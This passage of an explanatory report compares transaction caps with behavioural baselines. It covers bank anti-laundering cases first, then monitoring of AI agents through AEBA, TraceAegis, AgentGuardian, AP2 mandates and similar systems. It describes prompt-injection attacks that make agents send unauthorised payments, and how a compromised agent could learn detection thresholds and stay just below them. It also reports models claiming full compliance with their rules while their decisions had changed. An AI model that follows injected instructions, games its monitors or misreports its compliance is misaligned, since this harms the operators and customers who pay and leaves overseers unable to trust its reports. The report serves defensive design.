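A cap in the machines would have kept working on those accounts, as long as it didn't use the same field. But simple rules can fail too. In November 2012 the bank began using a new transaction code for some cash deposits and forgot to add it to the program that reported amounts of A$10,000 or more. Over nearly three years, the program missed 53,506 deposits, about 95% of the machine deposits it should have reported.

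The error was discovered in August 2015, when AUSTRAC couldn't find reports for two deposits. By late September, Commonwealth Bank had identified and reported every deposit it had missed. This supports the claim that a fixed rule is easy to audit, since a bank only has to list the large deposits and look for the matching reports. Commonwealth Bank began running this check routinely in September 2017.

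### What a cap would have limited

The bank accepted that introducing daily limits sooner would have disrupted the laundering. However, the limits would probably not have prevented it. The syndicate's A$20.6 million came to about A$84,000 a day. Nine accounts could have received that much under the later daily cap of A$10,000 per account, and the syndicate had 30. The launderers would have had to spread their deposits more evenly and visit the machines on more days.

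One account in AUSTRAC's claim shows how much money can arrive when a bank doesn't intervene quickly. A customer whose recorded occupation was "unemployed" opened it on 31 August 2015. By 11 September it had received A$54,050 in cash and triggered an alert. The bank reported its suspicion three days later, closed the alert and left the account open. Another A$364,700 arrived between then and 4 November.

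On four days in September the account received A$187,200 in 25 deposits, and the resulting alerts waited about a month for review. The later cap would have allowed at most A$40,000 through the machines on those four days. Over a longer period it would have guaranteed much less:

| Days from the bank's report until it stops deposits | Most that could arrive under a cap of A$10,000 a day |
|---|---|
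| 1 | A$10,000 |
| 3 | A$30,000 |
| 30 | A$300,000 |
| 52 (up to 4 November) | A$520,000 |

The last figure is higher than the amount that arrived without any cap, so a daily cap can't make up for a bank taking seven weeks to act on its suspicions.

Finding the launderers required monitoring. A cap treats a A$9,000 deposit by an unemployed customer the same as one by a café. It also can't reveal that people with different names are sending money to the same place. By 14 April 2015 the bank had connected 16 of the syndicate's accounts, which were sending money to the same account in Hong Kong. But 15 of those accounts received another A$9.24 million by the end of June.

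On 1 July the police asked the bank to block withdrawals from the suspicious accounts but keep accepting deposits, so that the police could seize the money before it left the country. This was in effect a limit of zero on outgoing payments from accounts that monitoring had identified. The bank could have set a similar limit during the 30 days' notice it gave customers before closing their accounts. In 20 cases the laundering continued during that period.

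### Limits that customers choose

Customers can also set a cap themselves. ING's *The EU regulation on Instant Credit Transfers* explains that the standard maximum for an instant transfer in euros was €100,000 until 9 October 2025. Banks in the euro area must now let customers set their own maximum, either per day or per payment. If an instant payment would exceed it, the bank must refuse the payment and tell the customer how to change the limit.

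Such a limit differs from customer to customer, as a baseline does, but it doesn't depend on past payments. It works on the first day, and a thief can't raise it by spending more. If the student sets €300 a day and the bank blocks the account on the second day of a theft, the loss is at most €600. The student may also know about next month's rent deposit, which wouldn't appear in the payment history.

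Limits that customers set for themselves protect them from theft and fraud, but they do not stop laundering, because a launderer will choose a high limit. They also protect only customers who ask for them. Under the 2024 regulation, a customer can change the limit at any time with immediate effect, so a fraudster posing as the bank can persuade the customer to raise it and then send the money.

Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, when a customer raises a limit in an app or by phone, the increase would take effect after four hours by default, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Customers could shorten the delay or switch it off, but they would have to wait for that change as well. The law firm Freshfields says that changing a spending limit would also require strong customer authentication, such as a password and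 a code sent to the customer's phone. Authentication helps if a thief has stolen the phone, but the delay is more useful when the customer has been fooled and will enter any code the fraudster asks for.

Because of the delay, an honest customer who wants to pay €20,000 for a car by instant transfer would have to raise the limit that morning. A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force, so not before October 2028.

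### Fairness between customers

A uniform limit applies one rule to everybody, and the bank doesn't have to judge what kind of person the customer is. Whether that is fair depends on what the bank tries to make equal. The table compares the €50,000 alert threshold from the first section with thresholds of three standard deviations above each customer's mean. "Room" is the extra money that could arrive in an average month without an alert:

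| Customer | False alerts, €50,000 for all | Room, €50,000 for all | False alerts, own threshold | Room, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Practically never | €48,800 | Once in 740 months | €600 |
| Restaurant | Once in 21 months | €10,000 | Once in 740 months | €18,000 |
| Importer | Practically every month | None | Once in 740 months | €750,000 |

The uniform limit flags the same amounts for every customer, and the importer gets nearly all the false alerts. Customer-specific thresholds give everyone the same chance of a false alert, but they let the importer move 1,250 times as much unexplained money as the student without triggering an alert.

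That equal chance also depends on whether the baseline fits. A freelance translator might receive about €1,000 in most months and €5,000 in three months of the year. With a full year of history, a €5,000 month scores only 1.7. But if the translator receives €900, €1,000 and €1,100 in the first three months, a fourth month of €5,000 scores 40. If the bank compares the translator with employees who receive €2,000 a month, with a standard deviation of €300, each €5,000 month scores 10. People with irregular incomes therefore suffer most when they are new to the bank or in the wrong peer group.

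Peer groups based on personal characteristics raise a harder problem. In its claim, AUSTRAC describes a pattern that Commonwealth Bank had identified by July 2015: the account holder was generally of Malaysian background and on a holiday visa, the account was new, somebody was splitting up cash deposits, and the money went abroad. The last three features concern the account and its use, but the first also fits many innocent visitors. A bank should test such a rule without the personal characteristic, because if the rule still catches every suspicious case, the characteristic only adds a burden for one group.

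Uniform limits can also burden groups unequally. If two restaurants each take €40,000 a month, one with 30% of it in cash and the other with 90% because its diners prefer cash, a cap of €20,000 a month on cash deposits doesn't affect the first. The second has €16,000 that it can't pay in, so it has to change how it works. To compare uniform limits with customer-specific baselines, a bank can calculate, for each group of customers, the false-positive rate and the share of legitimate payments refused.

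The worst mistake is to close an innocent customer's account. Commonwealth Bank ended its relationship with more than 4,800 of its 16.6 million customers between July 2012 and December 2017, or fewer than three in 10,000. The agreed facts don't show how many were innocent or which groups they belonged to. Banks that record the reason for each closure and the result of any complaint can at least check their own decisions.

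### Choosing a cap, a baseline or both

Four questions settle most cases:

| Question | A cap is better if | A baseline with alerts is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bank reverse the payment? | The money is gone in seconds | The money stays within reach during a review |
| How much history is available? | The account is new, or its history may be false | The bank has about a year of activity that it trusts |
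| How large could a single loss be? | One payment could do serious harm | Each payment is small and only the pattern matters |
| Who needs an explanation? | A customer needs to know at once why a payment failed | A trained reviewer can study the reasons for an alert |

Many accounts give mixed answers, and a bank can use both. The cap limits the loss in each period, and monitoring reduces the number of periods. Suppose the restaurant has €60,000 in its account when the thief gets in:

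| Controls | What happens | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alert only | The thief sends everything at once, and a reviewer reads the alert the next morning | €60,000 |
| Cap of €15,000 a day only | The owner notices on the seventh day, when the cap would have allowed €105,000 | €60,000 |
| Both | The first day's payments raise an alert, and the bank blocks the account on the second day | €30,000 |

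In this example, the thief can take everything if the bank uses only one of the two controls. The planned Payment Services Regulation also combines the two. HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook* reports that the regulation would require stronger transaction monitoring alongside its other protections against fraud.

The €30,000 figure holds only if the first day's payments raise an alert. The restaurant's profile triggers one when a new payee receives more than €5,000 in a month. A thief who sends €4,900 to each of three new payees a day stays below both that threshold and the cap, and takes €58,800 in four days. The bank could detect this theft with an alert on the number of new payees per day, because the restaurant seldom pays three in one day.

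## Building an expected-behaviour baseline for an AI agent

A company that runs AI agents can build their baselines in much the same order as a bank does for its customers, although each step needs some adjustment:

| Step | Bank customer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the unit | One customer | One deployment |
| Record the stated profile | The customer's answers on a form | The operator's declaration of task, tools, data, recipients and spending |
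| Find peers | Similar customers | Agents with the same role |
| Collect history | Payments | A log of the agent's actions |
| Update | After a review | After a review, and after any change of model, instructions or tools |

### One baseline for each deployment

It is better to build a baseline for each deployment than for each model, because one model can do very different jobs. A deployment is one AI agent set up by one operator for a given job, with given tools and permissions. Suppose a company runs two purchasing agents on the same model. One buys office supplies, with 30 orders a day averaging €80, and the other buys machine parts, with four orders a day averaging €6,000. A single baseline for the model would fit neither agent, since a €6,000 order is routine for the second and 75 times the average for the first.

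The same tool can need a different baseline in each deployment. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file-reading tool. A research assistant uses it to open office documents, while an IT support agent may use it to open system settings. If the two agents shared a baseline, the research assistant could open system settings without triggering an alert.

### The operator's declaration

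Here is an invented declaration for the agent that buys office supplies:

| Field | Declaration | The system raises an alert if |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Order what staff have requested | An order matches no open request |
| Tools | Supplier catalogue, order form, email | The agent calls any other tool |
| Data | Staff requests and price lists | The agent opens any other file |
| Recipients | Five approved suppliers | The agent orders from anyone else |
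| Spending | 30 orders a day, averaging €80 | The agent places more than 48 orders in a day, or one over €400 |

The threshold of 48 orders a day is based on the agent's first 60 working days, when its daily orders had a standard deviation of six. It is three standard deviations above 30 (30 + 3 × 6 = 48).

An operator can fill in this form more accurately than most bank customers can, since it chose the agent's tools and permissions itself. The first row also includes a check that banks can rarely make, because the operator can see the request behind each order, while a bank usually can't see the reason for a payment. But an operator who finds alerts tiresome can declare "any supplier", which is too broad in the same way as an expected turnover of €1 million to €5 million.

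Some fields are too varied to list in full. For example, a travel agent's declaration can't name every possible destination. AgentGuardian therefore groups the inputs from normal runs and turns each group into a general pattern. Its pattern for one tool accepted any text after learning from ten runs, but was much narrower after learning from 60.

### What the log has to contain

A log of which tools the agent used, and how often, is easy to keep but omits most of the information that helps detect attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked agent sessions. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used little more than tool names and reply lengths scored 0.64, while detectors that were also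 given the text going into and out of the tools scored up to 0.975.

The attacks mostly changed what the agent sent and received and left its choice of tools unchanged. Similarly, an order for printer paper and an order from a fraudster's shop use the same form and differ only in the supplier's name. Such small changes are hard to detect even when the detector can read the text. One text-based detector caught 21 of the 57 attacks that altered only a tool's input.

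### The AEBA proposal

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording agents' actions and comparing them with a baseline. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one author's proposal, not a standard. Sharif published the first version in April 2026 and replaced it on 26 August with a second, which keeps the same design and expires on 27 February 2027.

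Under AEBA, the software that runs the agent writes a signed record of each action, with the time, the type of action and details such as the tool, recipient and amount. Each record carries a sequence number and a short code calculated from the record before it, so anyone who deletes a record leaves a visible gap. A second program checks the signatures, and a third calculates the baseline, which has to cover at least these quantities:

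| Quantity | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 0.5 on average |
| Mix of action types | 12% payments, 88% other tool calls |
| Number of different tools used | 3 a day |
| Computing cost per task | €0.05 |
| Concentration of payment recipients | 0.20 |
| Peer groups | Office purchasing agents |
| Working hours, if it has any | Weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00 |

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each recipient's share of the agent's spending. If the agent divides its spending evenly between five suppliers, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20.

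AEBA requires a short-term and a long-term baseline, and recommends 24 hours and 90 days. A large gap between them is itself a warning, as with the restaurant's paired baselines. However, the 90-day baseline also moves, so it can miss a gradual change. If someone increases the agent's orders by one every ten days, the 90-day average lags only about five orders behind, which is less than one standard deviation. Like the bank, the operator therefore still needs a reference that changes only when a person approves it.

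A recognised authority signs a list of each peer group's members, along with the group's purpose and the dates for which the list is valid. This makes it harder for an agent to falsely claim membership of a group with a looser baseline. The draft leaves others to choose the authority, so the protection depends on them choosing a reliable one.

The deviation score for each action runs from 0, for behaviour identical to the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation observed during the baseline period. It combines the rate of activity, the type of action, the choice of tool and the comparison with peers. Each implementer chooses the weights, so the same action can score differently in two systems. Implementers must show the weights to the people who receive the alerts.

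The scale can also hide how far a day exceeds the baseline. If the busiest day in the baseline had 42 orders, a day with 45 and a day with 450 could both get the maximum score for volume. An alert should therefore show the number of orders as well as the score.

AEBA also requires signed notices when the operator changes the agent's code, the software it depends on or the model version. If behaviour shifts abruptly without such a notice, the system treats the shift as suspicious.

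In Sharif's worked example, an online shop's agent makes payments of around $40 and usually performs eight actions a minute. An attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent attempts 15 payments of $5,000 to a new recipient within 30 seconds. It also uses a payment service that it has seldom used before. By the time the system raises an alert and recommends suspending the agent, the attempted payments total $75,000.

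This is an easy case, since almost everything about the payments is unusual. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect an agent whose harmful behaviour has always been within its baseline. Santander had the same problem with its customer E.

### One day with three changes

Suppose the office purchasing agent orders from a new supplier at 10:00, the operator installs a new version of the model at 12:00, and the agent has placed 45 orders by the end of the day.

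The 45 orders alone shouldn't raise an alert. Their score is (45 − 30) / 6 = 2.5, below the threshold of three, and an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 45 orders on about one day in 160.

The new supplier should raise an alert, even if the order is for only €80, because the declaration names five suppliers and this is a sixth. One order in 45 barely changes the statistical measures, moving the concentration index only from 0.20 to 0.19. The update can't explain the order, which came two hours before it. A reviewer should find out whether a member of staff asked for this supplier or the agent found the name in an email or on a web page.

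Many such alerts will be false. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for prompt injection, examined its 14 false alarms and found that six came from web tasks, where legitimate browsing also leads to unfamiliar sites. The detector's confidence was above 99% for 12 of the 14, so a higher threshold would have removed few of them. Checking the supplier against the staff request is more useful because it adds information the detector didn't have.

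A model update should trigger a test of the agent, even if nothing looks wrong. The test is routine if the operator has a signed notice for the update. Without one, the model change alone should raise an alert.

The update is also a reason to look at the orders again. Suppose that the agent placed 15 of them before noon and 30 after. It normally places 15 in each half of the day, and if the two halves vary independently, the standard deviation for a half-day is 6 / √2, or about 4.2. The afternoon's score is then

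(30 − 15) / 4.2 = 3.5

That is above the threshold, although the score for the whole day was not. The operator can now compare the orders with the requests. If staff made 45 requests because the office is moving, the agent did its job. If they made only 30, the agent placed 15 orders that nobody asked for, perhaps because the new model orders again whenever a supplier's website is slow to reply.

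| Change | Compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 orders in a day | The agent's past days | No alert |
| One new supplier | The declaration | Alert |
| Model update | The signed notices | Test the agent, and raise an alert if there was no notice |
| 30 orders after the update | Past afternoons, then staff requests | Alert, which the reviewer closes if requests rose too |

### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

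*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns the usual order in which an agent uses its tools. One of the test agents reads a patient's symptoms, looks up the right medical departments and fetches a checklist from each.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels by the order in which they appear in normal runs. Tools that can swap places, such as the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry, go on the same level. It then splits each run into short sequences, one for each department, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". For a new run, TraceAegis checks whether its sequences appeared in the normal runs. If they did, a language model checks whether their conditions hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes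 the first check but fails the second.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Depending on the language model, it wrongly flagged between about 1% and 36% of the normal runs in the test. They don't report this false-positive rate, but it follows from their other figures, which imply that the test included 300 of the normal runs for each agent.

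On the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 abnormal runs with an unfamiliar sequence of tools, whichever model it used. Of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as a service request sent to the equipment department, it caught 64 to 130. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the agent's sequence of steps.

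AgentGuardian learns sequences too, along with normal inputs, working hours and running times, and it can stop the agent as well as raise an alert. Abaev and colleagues gave it 60 normal runs from each of two agents, then tested it on 40 more normal runs and ten misleading ones from each. It caught 18 of the 20 misleading runs and wrongly rejected eight of the 80 normal ones. It also flagged six normal runs in which the agent's model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. The researchers count these six separately, which is reasonable, but the user still didn't get the result in those runs.

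The table sets these results beside Zavrak's for one tree-based method on two data sets. The TraceAegis figures are for the DeepSeek-V3 model:

| Detector and test | Abnormal runs caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96% | 3% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 93% | 7% |
| AgentGuardian, two agents | 90% | 10% |
| Zavrak, 80 tasks in five fields | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, short sessions with over 2,000 tools | 64% | 27% |

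Even a 3% false-positive rate produces many false alarms for a busy agent. If the agent performs 10,000 runs a day and ten of them are harmful, the first detector in the table catches about ten and wrongly flags about 330, so 97% of its alerts are false. That share is as high as at the banks described earlier, again because harmful cases are rare.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports a much lower range for mainstream agent monitors, with 39.4% to 57.9% of their alarms raised on safe runs. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, which probably depends heavily on how many unsafe runs the tests contained.

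The choice of baseline can greatly change how many false positives a monitoring system raises. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of ordinary computer logs, added baselines for how much data each account reads from each table at each hour of the day. These baselines detected 29 of 39 simulated data thefts without adding any false positives. A version that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups, and a model that learned sequences of actions added 1,425 false positives a day.

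*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared fixed rules with a learned statistical baseline on 75 login scenarios, 51 of them suspicious. The fixed rules missed 35 of the suspicious scenarios and the baseline missed 38. A small language model that read a description of each scenario missed six, but it wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones. A baseline is therefore not necessarily better than a fixed rule, particularly against an attacker who works slowly enough to avoid a sudden change.

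### Products already in use

Microsoft offers risk detection for agents that use its identity service, Entra. It establishes a baseline of normal activity for an agent and has six kinds of detection. Two compare the agent with its usual behaviour, one to detect access to unfamiliar resources and the other to detect a sudden rise in sign-ins. The other four cover failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, sign-ins on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers risky, known attack patterns, and an administrator's finding that the agent is compromised. All six are "offline", meaning they don't assess a sign-in while it is happening.

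When a reviewer confirms that an agent is compromised, its risk rises to high, and the operator can set a policy that blocks high-risk agents. If an alert turns out to be harmless, the reviewer can choose "Confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, or "Dismiss risk", which closes the alert but lets similar activity trigger another. Wrongly confirming activity as safe could suppress later alerts. At NatWest, the software learned from wrongly closed alerts and became less likely to raise new ones.

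Monitoring sign-ins can miss changes in the purchasing agent's day. If the agent signs in once for every order, the 45 orders might count as a rise. The new supplier would not show up if the agent reached it through the usual ordering system, and none of the six detections covers a change of model. The operator would still need its own log of orders.

Other companies sell similar products. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system that first picks out unusual sessions with quick statistical and machine-learning checks, which limits the cost of further analysis. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the security company Exabeam was offering baselines for agents and comparisons between them. None of these descriptions includes a measured false-positive rate, so buyers should test a product on their own agents' logs before relying on it.

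### When the model changes overnight

An agent's behaviour can change overnight if its model is replaced, whereas a restaurant's business seldom changes that quickly. When Abaev and colleagues switched their two agents to a smaller model but kept the same tasks and tools, the number of normal runs that failed because of the model's own mistakes rose from four to 24 out of 40 for one agent and from two to 13 out of 40 for the other.

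The effect of changing an agent's model is hard to predict. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, moved agents between three models with the same memory and rules, and tested their compliance in 5,760 runs. Some model changes altered the agents' decisions significantly and others did not. Every model reported full compliance with the rules, including those whose decisions under pressure differed. After an update, the operator therefore has to check the orders the agent places rather than rely on asking it whether it still follows the purchasing policy.

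*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when the provider releases a new model version, the operator should suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, test the agent again and build a new baseline before letting it resume work.

This is less of a burden for the operator than for a bank, which can't rerun a restaurant's past year. The operator can give the updated agent 300 old staff requests in a test environment and compare its orders with the earlier ones. If none differs in a way that matters, the true rate of such differences is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same 3/*n* rule as for threshold tests. The test covers only familiar requests, so the operator should still watch the agent more closely for the first few days.

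The procedure also depends on knowing when the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same version name. An effect appeared in every May run but in no June run, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weaker evidence, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance. An inexpensive precaution is to run a fixed set of test requests every night and compare the results with previous nights' results, rather than rely on the provider's notices.

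### When many copies change together

Copies of an agent share a model and often its faults, whereas a bank's customers make their own decisions. Suppose an operator runs 200 copies of the purchasing agent in different offices, and after an update each places 33 orders a day instead of 30. Each copy's score is only 0.5, and comparing one copy with the others doesn't show the change because they have all changed. Yet together they place 600 extra orders a day, worth €48,000.

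The change is immediately clear in the average of all 200 copies. If the copies vary independently, that average has a standard deviation of 6 / √200, or about 0.42, so a rise of three orders has a score of about 7. But this requires someone to calculate the average across all the copies. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company with 45 customer service agents in three groups, each reporting to a separate monitoring system. Each system could find its own agents normal and miss a pattern across all of them.

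When 2,000 restaurants raised their prices, the bank could simply recalculate their baselines together. An operator should find the cause first, because a shift in every copy may be a fault in every copy. It can also keep some useful peers by updating only 20 of the 200 at first. On the first day, the difference between the updated copies and the other 180 has a score of

3 / (6 × √(1/20 + 1/180)) = 2.1

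After five days the score is 4.7. This comparison also allows for a busy week, which would raise orders in both groups.

### When every task is different

The clinic and purchasing agents in the TraceAegis tests do much the same thing every time, so their normal behaviour is fairly easy to learn. Other agents vary far more. Suppose a coding agent completes nine small repairs with 20 actions each and then moves a database, which takes 2,000. Its mean is 218 actions per task, with a standard deviation of about 626. If the next small repair takes 1,000 actions, it is only 1.2 standard deviations above that mean. Small repairs alone might have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of ten, which would put the same repair 98 standard deviations above the mean.

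A separate baseline for each type of task solves this if the agent has done that type of task before. Zavrak found that the detector without the text scored 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, but only 0.64 on new tasks, because it had mostly learned which tools each task normally uses. A comparable detector with the text dropped less, from 0.99 to 0.89.

For unfamiliar work, the operator can compare the agent's actions with the user's request. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats this as separate from monitoring for explicit signals, such as an agent repeating the same step. This comparison suits the coding agent, since deleting old files fits a request to clear disk space but not one to correct a spelling mistake. The monitor should take the request from the user's original message, because after a prompt injection the agent's description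 of its task may come from the attacker.

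## Whether AI agents need baselines, caps or both

Even with a good baseline, the operator of an AI agent has to decide what happens when the agent departs from it. Software can alert a reviewer, block the action or do both.

The argument for tailored monitoring is that no single cap suits every deployment. Of the two purchasing agents described earlier, the one that buys office supplies spends €2,400 on an average day (30 orders of €80), and the one that buys machine parts spends €24,000 (4 orders of €6,000). A cap of €500 a day would stop the first agent after six orders and prevent the second from placing any order of its usual size. A cap of €30,000 would suit the second but let the first spend more than 12 times its normal amount. AEBA, the draft format for agent baselines, is a detailed plan for tailored monitoring, although it doesn't argue against caps.

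The argument for hard caps is that agents act too fast for people to supervise. According to Sharif, agents act at 10 to 1,000 times the rate of human users. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that this speed makes it hard to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces the same way every time, and recommends more monitoring or human review where such limits are unreliable. IMDA is therefore closest to the third position, which is to use baselines and caps in layers.

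Vendors also argue for monitoring. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* states that no baseline for "normal" agent behaviour exists yet, and that speed is no longer a sign of fraud because an authorised agent can legitimately make hundreds of payments in seconds. FICO benefits if banks believe this, because it sells a model that learns each customer's or agent's own pattern. The first claim is plausible for a bank that has only just begun to see payments from its customers' shopping agents, but it is wrong for an operator with 60 days of its own agent's orders. The second claim is also too broad, because 200 orders a minute would still be highly unusual for the office purchasing agent.

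### What an agent can spend before it stops

Suppose a faulty agent makes 200 payments of €20 a minute. Then

loss = payments per minute × amount × minutes until the agent stops

| Control | Time until the agent stops | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, with a reviewer who needs five minutes | 5 minutes | €20,000 |
| Alert at 1:00, with a reviewer who arrives at 9:00 | 8 hours | €1,920,000 |
| Software suspends the agent when it detects the fault | 10 seconds | About €670 |
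| Cap of €500 | 7.5 seconds, after 25 payments | €500 |

The third row is the best reply to the argument for caps, because monitoring software that can suspend the agent on its own does almost as well as the cap. However, every false positive then interrupts legitimate work. One of the better detectors described earlier wrongly flagged about 3% of an agent's normal runs. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 normal runs a day would be wrongly suspended about 30 times a day. Automatic suspension therefore needs a higher threshold than an alert.

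The cap looks best in this example because €500 is presumably more than the agent needs. An agent that pays refunds for a large retailer might normally make 180 payments of €20 a minute, or about €1.73 million in an eight-hour day. A €500 cap would stop it about eight seconds into each day. The operator might set the cap at €2 million, but that would allow about €270,000 of faulty payments on an average day. If the standard deviation is 15 payments a minute, a baseline for speed would not help either, because a rate of 200 is only 1.3 standard deviations above normal.

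For an agent that issues refunds, the operator needs narrower limits than a cap on the daily total. The operator could allow one refund per order, for no more than the original price and only to the card used for the purchase. A faulty agent could still refund the wrong orders, but it couldn't send money to a stranger.

Baselines also depend more on secrecy than caps do. Sharif recommends keeping detection thresholds secret from agents and adding some randomness to them, because a compromised agent could learn a threshold and stay just below it. An operator can publish a cap of €500, because an attacker who knows the figure can plan to take exactly that much but no more.

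### A cap for each agent leaves the total open

Suppose a company runs 1,000 shopping agents, each with a cap of €500 a day. Together they can spend €500,000 a day without exceeding any cap. A fault in a shared model could increase all their spending at once, so they could reach that total in practice.

A shared cap on the total solves this, and the operator can set it much lower than €500,000. Suppose each agent spends €40 on an average day, with a standard deviation of €30. The caps are generous because a customer occasionally buys something expensive, but expensive purchases by different customers rarely fall on the same day. For *n* agents with standard deviation *s* and correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

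*s* × √[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ]

The average total is €40,000 in every case, but the correlation makes a large difference to the right cap:

| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of the total | Mean plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About €950 | About €42,800 |
| 0.1 | About €9,500 | About €68,600 |

If the operator assumes that the agents are independent and sets the shared cap at €50,000, the agents will reach it about one day in seven even if their correlation is only 0.1. Holidays and sales are enough to produce some correlation, so the operator should calculate the standard deviation from the daily totals instead of adding up the agents' separate variances.

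Suppose the agents have a shared cap of €70,000 and a bad update makes each one spend €60 more a day. Each agent now spends €100, which is two standard deviations above its mean and a fifth of its own cap. No agent triggers an alert, but the shared cap blocks further payments when the total reaches €70,000. Without it, the total would reach €100,000.

The operator should also keep the €500 cap on each agent. Without it, one faulty agent could use up the whole €70,000 and leave the other 999 unable to pay for anything.

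A shared cap is harder to build than a separate cap for each agent because many agents draw on it at the same time. Suppose the total stands at €69,900 and all 1,000 agents request a €20 payment at once. Only five of those payments fit under the cap. If the software checks every request against the old total before recording any of them, it approves all 1,000 and the total reaches €89,900. To prevent this, the software has to reserve each amount as part of the check and release it if the payment fails.

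Agents that can start other agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Under Sharif's draft, a child agent's permissions can't exceed its parent's. But a parent with a €500 cap could start ten children with €500 caps without breaking that rule, and together they could spend another €5,000. The children should draw on the parent's budget instead.

An attacker can also get around a per-identity limit by creating many identities. Sharif proposes an alert when one keyholder creates many new agents quickly. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities and permissions from one central system. An operator also needs such a system to know how many caps it has issued.

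### Caps in agent payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for payments that an AI agent makes for a user, in September 2025. Google has since given it to an industry association that writes authentication standards, according to *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase. If not, they sign an "open" mandate in advance with conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents it with the open one.

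The agent doesn't check its own limits. AP2's *Agentic Payments Protocol Documentation* states that preventing prompt injection is infeasible for now, so every agent counts as a potential attacker. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant checks the conditions on the goods, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the conditions on the payment. Both must use deterministic code for these checks, even if they use AI elsewhere. A malicious web page can make an agent request a payment of €5,000, but it can't change how the code checks that request.

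The card network may also check the payment mandate. It can then issue a token that replaces the card number and is valid only for the authorised purchase. Mastercard has its own scheme for recording a user's authorisation, called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, discusses it alongside AP2.

A payment mandate can restrict the amount of each payment, the total, the number and frequency of payments, the dates, the payees and the cards or accounts. Here is how three of these limits would work for the office purchasing agent, which places up to 48 orders on a busy day:

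| Limits in the mandate | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|
| €400 per payment | No maximum |
| €400 per payment and 48 payments | €19,200 |
| €400 per payment, 48 payments and a budget of €4,000 | €4,000 |

The €4,000 budget covers 48 orders at the average price of €80, with €160 left over. The operator would also list the five approved suppliers as the only payees, so the agent couldn't pay a fraudster's shop.

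AP2's budget is a running total for the life of the mandate and doesn't reset each day. To allow €4,000 a day for 20 working days, the operator has to sign a mandate for €80,000, and a faulty agent could spend all of it on the first morning. Signing a new €4,000 mandate each day is safer and fits AP2's advice to let an open mandate expire as soon as the agent's task allows, but it requires one approval a day.

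Developers also need to check the units. The documentation defines the maximum per payment in cents, so 20000 means $200, but its example budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who enters 20000 as a budget of $200 could authorise $20,000. Trying a payment one cent over each limit before the agent goes live would reveal the mistake.

AP2 defines no payment limit that caps total spending across mandates, so €500 mandates from 1,000 users or offices still allow €500,000 in total. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, and a shared budget could be one. A company could also make all its agents pay from one account that holds only €70,000.

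Budgets also miss mistakes that are too small to exceed them. In the earlier example, fifteen orders that nobody requested would bring the office agent's spending for the day to only about €3,600. A checkout mandate can list the acceptable products and quantities, so it could stop such orders in advance, but only if the operator knows what staff want when it signs the mandate.

### Official guidance on limits and monitoring

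Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework in January 2026 and called it the first in the world to give companies comprehensive guidance on deploying agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). IMDA revised it in May. The guidance leaves organisations to choose their own figures.

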